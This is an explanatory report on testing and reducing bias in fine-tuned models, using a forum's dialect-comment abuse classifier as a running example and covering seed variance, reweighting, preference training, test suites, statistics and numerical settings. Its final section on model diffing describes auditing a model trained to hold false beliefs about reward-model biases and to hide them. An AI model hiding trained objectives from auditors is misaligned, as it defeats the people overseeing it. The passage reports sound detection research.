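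Methods that reduce bias can increase disagreement between models trained with different random seeds. Long and colleagues trained models to predict students' performance and then applied a fairness correction to each. The correction narrowed the gap between groups and lowered accuracy slightly, but for 20% of the students, predictions became split almost evenly across seeds.

They explain this with a classifier that has a single threshold. Without a fairness rule, one threshold gives the fewest errors. A rule that limits the gap between groups excludes that threshold and leaves two equally accurate ones, one on each side of it. Chance may determine which of the two a training run finds, and this changes the result for everyone whose score falls between them.

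Averaging the scores of several runs is a simple remedy, and Long and colleagues prove that disagreement falls exponentially as more models are added to the average. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the runs share. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes another approach, which finds a group of cases on which two models disagree, corrects whichever model is wrong on average for that group, and repeats. This method needs labelled cases in every such group, and the forum may have only a few dozen. The forum would do better to average its runs and send a moderator the comments on which the runs disagree.

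### How many runs to make, and what to report

The number of runs depends on how much the gap varies between seeds and how small a difference the forum wants to detect. If σ is the standard deviation of the gap between seeds, then two single runs must differ by about

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

before the difference exceeds ordinary seed variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two training methods, the forum needs about

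15.7 × σ² / d²

runs of each. Suppose σ is 3 percentage points. A difference between two single runs then means little unless it exceeds 8.3 points, and detecting a true difference of 5 points takes six runs of each method.

Ginjala and colleagues warn that their figures, based on six runs, are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Under the usual assumptions, the true σ could be 0.6 to 2.5 times the value estimated from six runs, or 0.7 to 1.8 times the value estimated from ten. Fine-tuning on 2,000 comments takes little compute, so the forum should do ten runs.

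A team should report the number of runs, along with the average and standard deviation of each group's error rates and of the gap between groups. The error rates are needed because the gap can also shrink when the classifier gets worse for everyone else. The team should separately report the results for the model it will use, with the uncertainty that comes from the test comments.

Organisations that can't afford repeated runs could test several versions of a model saved during one run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap between groups varied about as much from one pass through the data to the next within a run as it did across 200 separate runs. However, their networks had stopped improving long before the versions they compared. Fine-tuning often lasts only one to three passes, so early versions may differ just because the model is still learning.

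If the forum keeps the run with the smallest measured gap, it may choose a classifier that is no fairer than the others and underestimate its true gap. Suppose all ten classifiers have a true gap of 12 points, and the test includes 50 acceptable comments from each group. Each measured gap would have a standard error of about 6.4 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest of the ten measured gaps would average about 3 points. Runs tested on the same comments share many of these errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

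If the classifiers do differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. With independent errors, that part is roughly

σ² / (σ² + m²)

where m is the standard error of the measurement. With σ at 3 points and m at 6.4, only 18% of the apparent advantage is real. With 200 acceptable comments per group, m falls to 3.2 and the real part rises to 47%. The forum can still choose a run this way, provided that it measures the winner again on different comments. The winning seed will have no special advantage when the forum retrains on new data.

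### Weighting the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so 50 acceptable dialect comments count for little among 2,000. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In practice, training keeps raising the weight of groups with high losses. A simpler method, resampling, draws equally from every group.

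Both methods depend on how the developer defines the groups. The forum's sample of reported comments contains 200 comments in the dialect, and 150 of them are abusive. If the forum defines two groups, dialect and other, resampling raises the dialect's share of the training examples from 10% to 50%, but three-quarters of those examples are still abusive, so the misleading link between dialect and abuse appears more often in training. If it defines four groups, by dialect and label together, resampling draws a quarter of the examples from each, which removes the link. Each acceptable dialect comment then counts ten times as much as in ordinary training.

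Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested this with digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. They selected training data in which a cue matched the label 95% of the time in one group and 80% of the time in another. In the comments, the cue was a mention of gender, and the groups were comments that mentioned religion and comments that did not. In the test data, the cue predicted nothing. The table averages the results over group DRO, resampling and all four datasets:

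| How the researchers defined the groups for weighting | Accuracy on the worse-off group | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| By the group with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| By that group and the label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| At random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| By the cue and the label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| By the cue, the group and the label | 79.2% | 2.0 |

The results in the first four rows are too close to rank, but weighting by the group with the gap clearly didn't help. It helped to break the link between the cue and the label that had caused the gap. Splitting the right groups more finely did no harm, and the method still beat ordinary training when half of the group annotations were wrong.

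The forum should therefore find out why its classifier flags dialect comments before weighting any comments. If the cause is mistaken labels, weighting will give the mistakes more influence. Group DRO also works less well for very small groups, because a large model can memorise 50 comments. Once their loss is close to zero, Group DRO stops giving them extra weight.

### Debiasing an intermediate model

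Another option is to correct the model on one dataset before fine-tuning it on the one that matters. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* tests two ways of doing this. The first adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + α × Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when someone removes the word w from the text x, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers words such as "Muslim", so the model learns to rely on them less. The second trains a small classifier to guess the writer's dialect from the model's internal representation, while training the model to make it fail.

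The researchers then replaced the last layer with a new one and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without any correction. The table shows how often the final classifier wrongly flagged harmless text. The first two rows are for newspaper sentences that mention a group, and the third is for tweets in African American English. The researchers assumed that all of these sentences and tweets were harmless.

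| Intermediate and final data | No intermediate step | Ordinary intermediate model | Debiased intermediate model | Debiased, with only the last layer trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront posts, then Gab posts | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 15.6% |
| Gab posts, then Stormfront posts | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| One Twitter dataset, then another | 21.2% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 35.2% |

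Debiasing the intermediate model helped a little in each case, but the first two improvements are uncertain because the corresponding results without an intermediate step varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. In a task that requires working out which person a pronoun refers to, the extra step widened the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 8.0 to 9.3 points. Trying to remove two biases at once also failed with one pair of datasets.

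Applying the word penalty directly to the final dataset worked better for the Gab and Stormfront posts, though it made the classifiers less accurate. It didn't help on the tweets. Because the forum has its own training data, it could try the direct method first, using a list of dialect greetings that outsiders misread.

### Retraining only the last layer

A fine-tuned model may recognise genuine signs of abuse while its last layer still gives dialect spelling too much weight. If so, the forum could retrain only that layer, using equal numbers of comments from each combination of dialect and label. This takes seconds.

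The last column of the table above shows that freezing all but the last layer reduced wrong flags in one case and nearly doubled them in the other two, possibly because a frozen model has to rely on simple cues it already represents. This was not a full test of the method, because the researchers didn't balance the final data. But in the earlier experiments on group shares and planted image cues, changing the fine-tuning data also worked less well when only the last layer was trainable.

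The forum also has very little balanced data, since it can take at most 50 comments from each of the four combinations, or 200 in total. A last layer with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any labels on 200 comments, including wrong ones, so it would need a strong penalty on large weights. The method takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but the forum shouldn't rely on it.

### Adjusting preference training for annotator bias

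Organisations that train a chatbot on preferences have a different problem, because annotators may share a taste that has nothing to do with quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model, treats every choice as evidence of quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, published a version that gives each annotator k a bias θₖ towards a chosen attribute, such as length:

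P(annotator k prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂)))

As before, d is the difference in score between the answers. δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates the biases along with the model.

Suppose that at some point in training the model gives two answers equal scores, and an annotator's bias towards long answers is 1. DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.5 whichever answer the annotator chose. BA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.27 if the annotator chose the long answer, because the bias partly explains that choice, and 0.73 if the annotator chose the short answer despite the bias.

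A developer can't tell from annotators' choices how much of a shared preference is bias. If the score of every long answer rises by 1 and every annotator's bias toward long answers falls by 1, the formula gives the same probabilities. Long answers may really be better, so the developer must specify which attribute counts as bias and how often the trained model should show it. By default, the method keeps the attribute as frequent as it was before preference training, which also preserves any bias the model already had.

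Ferrara and colleagues tested this on answers signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured names suggesting a woman and names suggesting a Black person. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of signing with such a name was:

| Training | Name suggesting a woman | Name suggesting a Black person |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.5% | 52.1% |
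| DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| DPO with group DRO | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias per attribute | 49.2% | 55.5% |

Group DRO barely helped because it deals with differences between groups of annotators, and most of this bias was common to all of them. BA-DPO removed 93% to 95% of the shift here and 81% to 91% in a smaller model. One shared bias per attribute worked about as well as separate ones, so the method didn't need a record of who had made each choice. However, the test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated annotators chose according to the same formula that it assumes.

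With 227 real annotators, the results were more modest. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. BA-DPO does not address undeclared attributes. It also has not been tested with real annotators and a social attribute such as dialect, or with as few as 2,000 comparisons.

### Targeted LoRA training

The most direct approach is to find the groups a model represents worst and train it on their answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. They compared the answers with a real survey using

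distance = (1/9) × Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at k or below. A distance of 0 means identical distributions.

For each of two models, they took the five groups with the largest distances and trained LoRA matrices on about 1,000 to 1,200 of those groups' most common answers to questions that weren't about religion. In Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, the average distance for its five groups, all American, fell by 16.8%. In Qwen3-4B, whose five groups were all Chinese, it rose by 13.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094).

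Even in Bielik, where training succeeded, the results got worse for some groups. Training pushed the model's answers towards higher numbers for nearly every group. As a result, the distance fell by 10.4% for the Slovak groups but rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups, who are mostly secular. The five groups the model matched worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across the 58 groups outside the training set was not significant, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this.

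Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn the correction, but the two models also differed in their earlier tuning and in how far off they were to begin with. Each result comes from one training run and one survey question. The five groups in each comparison shared that run, so we can't infer even from Bielik's low p-value (0.002) whether another seed would give the same result. If the forum tries a correction like this for the dialect, it should do ten training runs with the correction and ten without, and compare the error rates for every group it can identify, including those the correction wasn't meant to help.

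## Testing the fine-tuned model and tracing a bias to its source

The forum could test its classifier by holding back some of the labelled comments and counting how often the classifier agrees with the annotators. If the annotators share a bias, this test counts the classifier as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

### How a good score can hide a shared bias

Suppose the test includes 50 harmless dialect comments, and the annotators labeled 8 of them abusive because they mistook a friendly greeting for an insult. The classifier has learned the same mistake, so it flags those 8 and 2 others. Its actual false positive rate on these comments is 10 out of 50, or 20%. But the rate measured against the annotators' labels is 2 out of 42, or 4.8%, because the 8 greetings are counted as correctly detected abuse. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments outside the dialect, it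 appears more lenient towards dialect speakers when it is twice as harsh.

Research on hate-speech detection has relied heavily on tests of this kind. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can do well on them by learning simple rules that happen to fit the dataset's biases.

One remedy is to use different annotators for the training data and the test comments. The classifier then can't raise its test score by copying one annotator's habits, which had a large effect in the experiments by Geva and colleagues. But both groups may make the same mistakes if they read the same guidelines and sample answers, so the forum also needs a second set of guidelines for the same policy, written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

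Ideally, one new group of annotators would label the test comments under the old guidelines, and another would label them under the second set. If the classifier already scores low against the first group's labels, it has probably learned the original annotators' habits. If its score drops only against the second group's labels, the guidelines are the more likely cause. The second guidelines may also define abuse differently, so someone who knows the policy should read the comments the two groups labeled differently. Both groups need some annotators who read the dialect well, or everyone may misread the greeting again.

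### Paired inputs

The forum can use paired inputs to test the classifier without deciding which comments are abusive. It takes a comment and writes a second version that differs only in a group cue, such as a dialect greeting in place of a standard one. If dialect speakers confirm that both versions mean the same thing, the classifier should treat them the same way.

Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the classifier flags only the dialect version, and c the number in which it flags only the standard version. Then

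difference in flagging rates = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the classifier flags both versions in 14 of 200 pairs, only the dialect version in 26, and only the standard version in 6. It therefore flags 20% of the dialect versions and 10% of the standard ones, a difference of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.4 points. With two separate samples of 200 comments and the same rates, the margin would be 6.9 points, because the comments would also differ in subject and tone.

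The classifier may be reacting to a dialect greeting because it is an unusual word. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, faced a similar problem when testing whether eight recent language models favour people with upper-class Chilean surnames. The models scored invented profiles for purposes such as hiring and university selection. Each profile appeared with an upper-class surname, with a common surname and with no name, and some also appeared with a rare surname that had no particular link to class. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores to profiles with any kind of surname. Comparing only upper-class surnames with no name would have made this look like a class bias. The forum could similarly add a third version of each comment, with an odd spelling unrelated to the dialect.

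Paired inputs test only the cues that someone has thought of, and they work best when the cue is a single word. Dialects also differ in grammar and spelling, and a comment rewritten from one dialect into another may not sound like anything a real user would post.

### Functional test suites

A functional test suite is a collection of short test cases, grouped by the ability they test. HateCheck, the best-known suite for hate speech, has 3,728 cases in 29 groups. Röttger and colleagues chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles hateful text, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers removed any case on which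 fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

They tested two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two classifiers that they had fine-tuned from BERT on different Twitter datasets, here called A and B. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classified correctly.

| Test cases | BERT, dataset A | BERT, dataset B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
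| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

The two BERT classifiers had almost the same F1 scores on held-out data from their own datasets, 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100. No one could have predicted from those scores that the first would get four-fifths of neutral mentions wrong. SiftNinja did well on most harmless cases because it flagged hardly anything, which is why a suite needs both kinds of text.

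These systems date from 2020 and early 2021, but newer models still have uneven results. In one group of tests from *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, 12 models that had not been fine-tuned for the task recognised between 29% and 94% of implicit insults.

Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. General test suites also omit much of what matters in a particular community. For example, *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends HateCheck to ten languages, drops the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

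The forum should therefore write its own test cases with the help of dialect speakers. These could include greetings that outsiders misread, insults that friends use affectionately, complaints that quote an insult, and real threats in the dialect. If the classifier fails a test, the forum can add similar comments to the training data, but it must then write new test cases, or the next test will be circular too.

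### Why internal associations are a poor substitute

Some bias tests never give the model a task. They measure how closely its internal representations link a group with other ideas. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does this with word embeddings. For a word w and two lists of words A and B, such as male and female words, it computes

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

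where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The WEAT score is the difference between the average s of two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about family, divided by the standard deviation of s.

If such scores predicted behaviour, the forum could compare base models without labelling anything. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether they do, using hundreds of models. They made word embeddings more or less biased, trained systems on them to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech, and compared the WEAT scores with the gaps in the systems' errors. No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. For English hate speech, WEAT scores correlated negatively with the gap in true positive rates when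 they rebalanced the embeddings' training text, but positively when they adjusted the finished embeddings.

Internal measures of bias can fail to correlate with bias in a task partly because the two use different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks themselves and finds moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a different internal measure correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset, but there was almost no correlation when the internal measure used another dataset (r² = 0.025).

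Tests of current generative models have the same problem. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three standard tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. The standard tests did no better than chance at identifying the least biased of seven models. Bias in one writing task also did little to predict bias in another.

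Abdullah X asked models to guess, from a surname alone, how prestigious a person's university or school was. The models put 6 to 62 percentage points more probability on high-status answers for upper-class surnames than for common ones. But in the matched decisions, the effect of an upper-class surname was practically zero for five of the eight models, and the other three showed no consistent advantage. The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, though with only eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects were also so small that there was little for the associations to predict. Still, the result shows that a model can have a strong association that has little effect on its decisions.

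The main evidence on the other side comes from Sivakumar and colleagues, who found that gender bias in a model's internal probabilities closely matched gender bias in its answers to prompts. They used the same sentences and the same measure for both. When they tested other characteristics, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier research, with weak links in some studies of fine-tuning and stronger ones in prompting and summarisation. An internal score seems to predict behaviour well only when it measures nearly the same thing as the task. The forum can test its classifier directly, so it has little reason to rely on an internal score.

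### How certain is the gap?

The forum now tests the classifier on comments that new annotators, including fluent dialect readers, have labelled. It wrongly flags 10 of 50 harmless dialect comments (20%) and 40 of 400 other harmless comments (10%), a gap of 10 points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With these figures, the gap is 10 ± 11.5 points, or about −1.5 to 21.5 points. There may be no gap, or the classifier may be three times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it is in the dialect.

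This formula is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 test items in which intervals of this type for a single model, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the test items were also too narrow. If the classifier had flagged none of the 50 dialect comments, the formula would have given a margin of error of zero, although the true rate could easily be 5%.

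Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples and mention a method by Newcombe, which calculates a better interval for each rate and combines the two into an interval for the gap. For the forum, Newcombe's method gives 0.6 to 23.3 points. A Bayesian calculation that treats all error rates as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same interval. It also gives a probability of about 98% that the classifier's false positive rate is higher for the dialect. These two intervals just exclude zero and the usual one just includes it, so the forum shouldn't base its decision on whether an interval includes zero. All three methods leave the size of the gap very uncertain.

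Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 dialect comments. Testing 4,000 other comments instead of 400 would narrow the margin only from 11.5 points to 11.1. To get a margin of 5 points with the same error rates, the forum needs about 380 harmless dialect comments. A random sample would need more than 10,000 comments to include that many, so the forum should search for dialect comments first and then sample randomly from those. About 10% will be abusive, so it has to label roughly 420 to get 380 harmless ones. Where possible, it should take only one comment per user, because comments by the same person tend to be similar and so provide less information.

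### Tracing the gap with two base models and two label sets

If the larger test confirms the gap, the forum has to decide whether to replace the base model or the labels. Cross-tuning, which the experiments on cognitive biases used with two instruction datasets, can help with this decision. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a second base model from a different family.
2. Have new annotators relabel the same 2,000 training comments under the second guidelines, so that the two training sets differ only in their labels.
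3. Fine-tune each base model on each label set with three random seeds, which gives 12 classifiers.
4. Measure every classifier's gap on the enlarged test set, and keep its sign, so that a gap against dialect speakers and one in their favour can cancel out.

The people who label the test comments should not have worked on either training set. If they had worked on the second, for example, classifiers trained on it would score higher just for reproducing those people's labeling habits.

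Suppose the average gaps over three seeds are these, in percentage points:

| | Original labels | New labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Second base model | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Average | 9.5 | 3 | |

The label effect is 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points, and the model effect is 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 points. Each is a difference between two averages of six classifiers. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, each effect has a standard error of

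3 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 1.7

The label effect is almost four times its standard error, so the original labels clearly widened the gap. The model effect is smaller than its standard error, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 5 points, so the forum can't tell whether the choice between these two models matters.

The procedure measures only differences between classifiers. With the new labels, an average gap of 3 points remains. This gap may come from a bias that both base models share, from the choice of comments, which was the same for every classifier, or from a mistake that both groups of annotators made. A small model effect therefore doesn't mean that the base models are unbiased.

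Experiments have found large effects from both the fine-tuning data and the pretrained model. The two BERT classifiers in the HateCheck tests had the same base model but were fine-tuned on different data. On cases that differed only in which group they named, the classifier trained on dataset A was right 35% of the time when the group was women and 69% to 74% of the time for each of the other six groups. The classifier trained on dataset B did worst on disabled people, at 37%. In their English hate-speech experiments, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the same labels with two types of pretrained word embeddings. Precision (the share of flagged texts that were hateful) was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women with one type, and 4 points lower with the other. Each comparison varied only one factor, so neither can show whether the data or the pretrained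 model mattered more.

### Adding the uncertainty from the test comments

The standard error of 1.7 covers only the variation between seeds. A different sample of test comments would also have changed the gaps. All 12 classifiers were tested on the same comments, so some of this sampling error cancels out in the comparison. How much cancels depends on how often the classifiers disagree, and no simple formula gives the amount in advance.

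The forum can estimate the standard error from the choice of comments by resampling. It draws 380 comments at random from the 380 harmless dialect comments, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the other comments, recalculates both effects for all 12 classifiers on this sample, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 label effects is the estimated standard error for the label effect.

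Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a version that resamples the seeds at the same time, and showed how much leaving out one source can matter. They pretrained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds and tested two ways of reducing gender bias using text with "he" and "she" swapped. One trained new models on this text from the start, and the other added some of it after ordinary pretraining. They scored bias by how closely a model's choices for 60 occupations followed the real shares of men and women in those jobs. Training from the start had the lower bias score, 0.192 compared with 0.256. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, which looks conclusive, but 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both.

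Resampling three seeds per combination would understate their contribution to the standard error by nearly a fifth, so the forum can keep the 1.7 from the formula and resample only the comments. If that gives a standard error of 1.5, the total is √(1.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.3. The 95% interval for the label effect is then about 2 to 11 points, so the labels would still be the first thing to fix.

### When retraining is impossible

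An organisation that can't retrain the model can look for the source of the bias using methods that need fewer resources, but none of them shows how different labels or a different base model would have changed the results.

If the organisation has the training data, it can ask fluent dialect readers to relabel the dialect comments, of which the forum's set contains only 200. If the original annotators marked as abusive 20% of the dialect comments these readers consider harmless, but only 2% of other harmless comments, the labels are a likely source of the bias. The organisation can also train a simple word-counting classifier on the original labels, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer. That classifier has no pretraining, so any gap between its error rates on dialect and other comments must come from the data. The fine-tuned model could still have got the same bias from both pretraining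 and the fine-tuning data, as the earlier experiments with biographies and toxic comments suggest.

If the forum has the base model, it can run the same paired inputs on both the base and fine-tuned models and measure bias the same way. Sivakumar and colleagues did this for general instruction tuning. In Mistral and Falcon models, the pattern of bias across occupations before tuning correlated above 0.98 with the pattern after, though tuning made the bias somewhat smaller. A similar match in the forum's models would suggest that the bias was inherited. A mismatch would be weaker evidence against inheritance, because some inherited tendencies appear only after fine-tuning.

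A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can find a model's biases but not trace them. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, extended paired-input testing to chatbots. They took 385 questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether one group is lazier than another, and rewrote each in six ways, for example by swapping the order of the groups or calling the question hypothetical. The six models they tested gave 5% to 26% more biased answers to the rewritten questions than to the originals. One model declined to choose between men and women when asked who was lazier, but chose men when the question followed the sentence "Both men and women are portrayed as degraded." A single changed answer can be due to chance, so a tester should ask each version several times. If swapping the order changes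 the answer, the model may simply favour whichever group comes first.

### Numerical settings

The same model can also give different results on different software or hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and many providers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones because they are faster and need less memory. If a model's score for a comment is s, the threshold is t, and the rounding changes the score by δ, the decision can change only if

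|s − t| ≤ |δ|

so only comments close to the threshold are at risk.

*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, November 2026) measured how the way a computer does arithmetic affects fairness audits, keeping the models, records and thresholds fixed. The records were public ones on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. On a language model with 4 billion weights, strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same 204,204 decisions as a more precise 64-bit reference. A faster setting, which rounds numbers before multiplying them, changed about 40 decisions, and an 8-bit version changed 3,654, or 1.8%.

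The verdict changed most clearly for a 24-billion-parameter model that classified people as employed or not. The audit compared men with women and allowed a gap of up to 5 points. Demographic parity compares the shares of men and women classified as employed. For equalized odds, the audit took the difference between men and women in true positive rate and in false positive rate, and used the larger of the two.

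| | Strict 32-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit, with the same number classified as employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share classified as employed | 44.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Demographic parity gap | 5.67 points | 4.17 points | 5.41 points |
| Equalized-odds gap | 5.15 points | 3.94 points | 4.81 points |

The model failed both tests with 32-bit arithmetic and passed both in the 8-bit version, but this doesn't mean the 8-bit version was fairer. It classified many more people as employed, and when Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold to cancel this out, the model failed demographic parity again. The remaining improvement in equalized odds was small enough to be due to chance.

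The 8-bit version also rounded the stored weights and ran on different software, so it changed more than the arithmetic. Changing only the arithmetic did not alter the verdict of any planned test. It did alter one verdict in an additional analysis that weighted people to represent the population, where a gap of 4.999 points became 5.01 on one graphics processor and 5.03 on another. At the thresholds that Zhang and Chu had fixed in advance, verdicts changed only where the sampling interval already included the limit. Retraining with a new seed had a larger effect than changing only the arithmetic, altering 6 of 60 verdicts for a small neural network.

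For the forum, numerical settings are a smaller source of error than the 50 dialect comments or the random seed, but they are easy to control. The forum should run its final test with the same number format, software and hardware that it will use on live comments, and record all three. If it later switches to an 8-bit version to save money, it should repeat the test and check whether the share of flagged comments has changed. Zhang and Chu also warn that a company could pick whichever settings let its model pass. They recommend that the auditor choose the acceptable settings before seeing any scores, then report the range of results across those settings separately from the sampling interval.

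## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base to see what changed

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find out what fine-tuning changed. It can reveal biases that nobody thought to test for, whereas the tests described so far check for a bias that someone already suspects, such as the classifier misreading dialect greetings. Model diffing won't reveal a bias that the model inherited from its base and that fine-tuning did not change.

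Researchers have mostly built these methods for models that generate text. So suppose the forum also fine-tunes a chatbot on answers its moderators wrote.

### Comparing output scores

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

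Δᵥ(x) = fine-tuned score of v − base score of v

Suppose the text is "My new neighbour is a", and four of the possible next words have these scores:

| Next word | Base score | Fine-tuned score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 6.0 | 6.1 | +0.1 |
| friend | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| baker | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| criminal | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

"Teacher" is still the most likely word in both models. If these four words were the only options, fine-tuning would raise the probability of "criminal" from 1.0% to 4.6%. Someone reading a few of the chatbot's answers would probably miss that change, but "criminal" has by far the largest difference between the models.

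One text proves little, so the method repeats the comparison many times:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, such as random web pages.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Count how often each token was among them, and list the 100 most frequent.

This comparison requires the full output scores of both models, and both must split text into the same tokens. It doesn't require the training data or access to the models' internals.

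The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained to hide those beliefs. Without any targeted probing, Diff Mining listed tokens related to more than a third of these biases, so it may have missed as many as 34. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, ranked fifth in the list, and "chocolate" ranked eighth.

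The list provides leads that someone still has to interpret. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "aluminum" and "atomic" would have to work out that the model was biased toward quoting the atomic numbers of elements.

The choice of texts also affects which biases the comparison can detect. Multilingual texts brought out words for colours, which pointed to a bias about Spanish answers, and school maths problems brought out "odds", which pointed to a bias about probabilities. The forum should therefore include dialect text among its reference texts.

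A second version of the method groups tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about code comments, it largely separated the two subjects. It also found a group consisting almost entirely of capitalized word fragments, which came from the headings in the training documents. A test for false facts would miss this kind of unintended change.

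### Averaging internal changes

Inside a model, each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and compared the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

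Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out, while a shift common to all texts remains. The researchers then converted δ into the tokens it makes most likely. They also amplified it by adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. With δ amplified, its joke about a barista and a physicist included "a cozy cat coffee". Both techniques require access to the internals of both models, which the forum has because it downloaded the weights.

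Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with known planted changes, including false facts, harmful advice and a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 had to describe the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the activation results and five prompts to try on both models, it got at least the broad objective right for 91% of them. Without those results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It identified specific details for 30% of the models when it had the results and 1% when it didn't.

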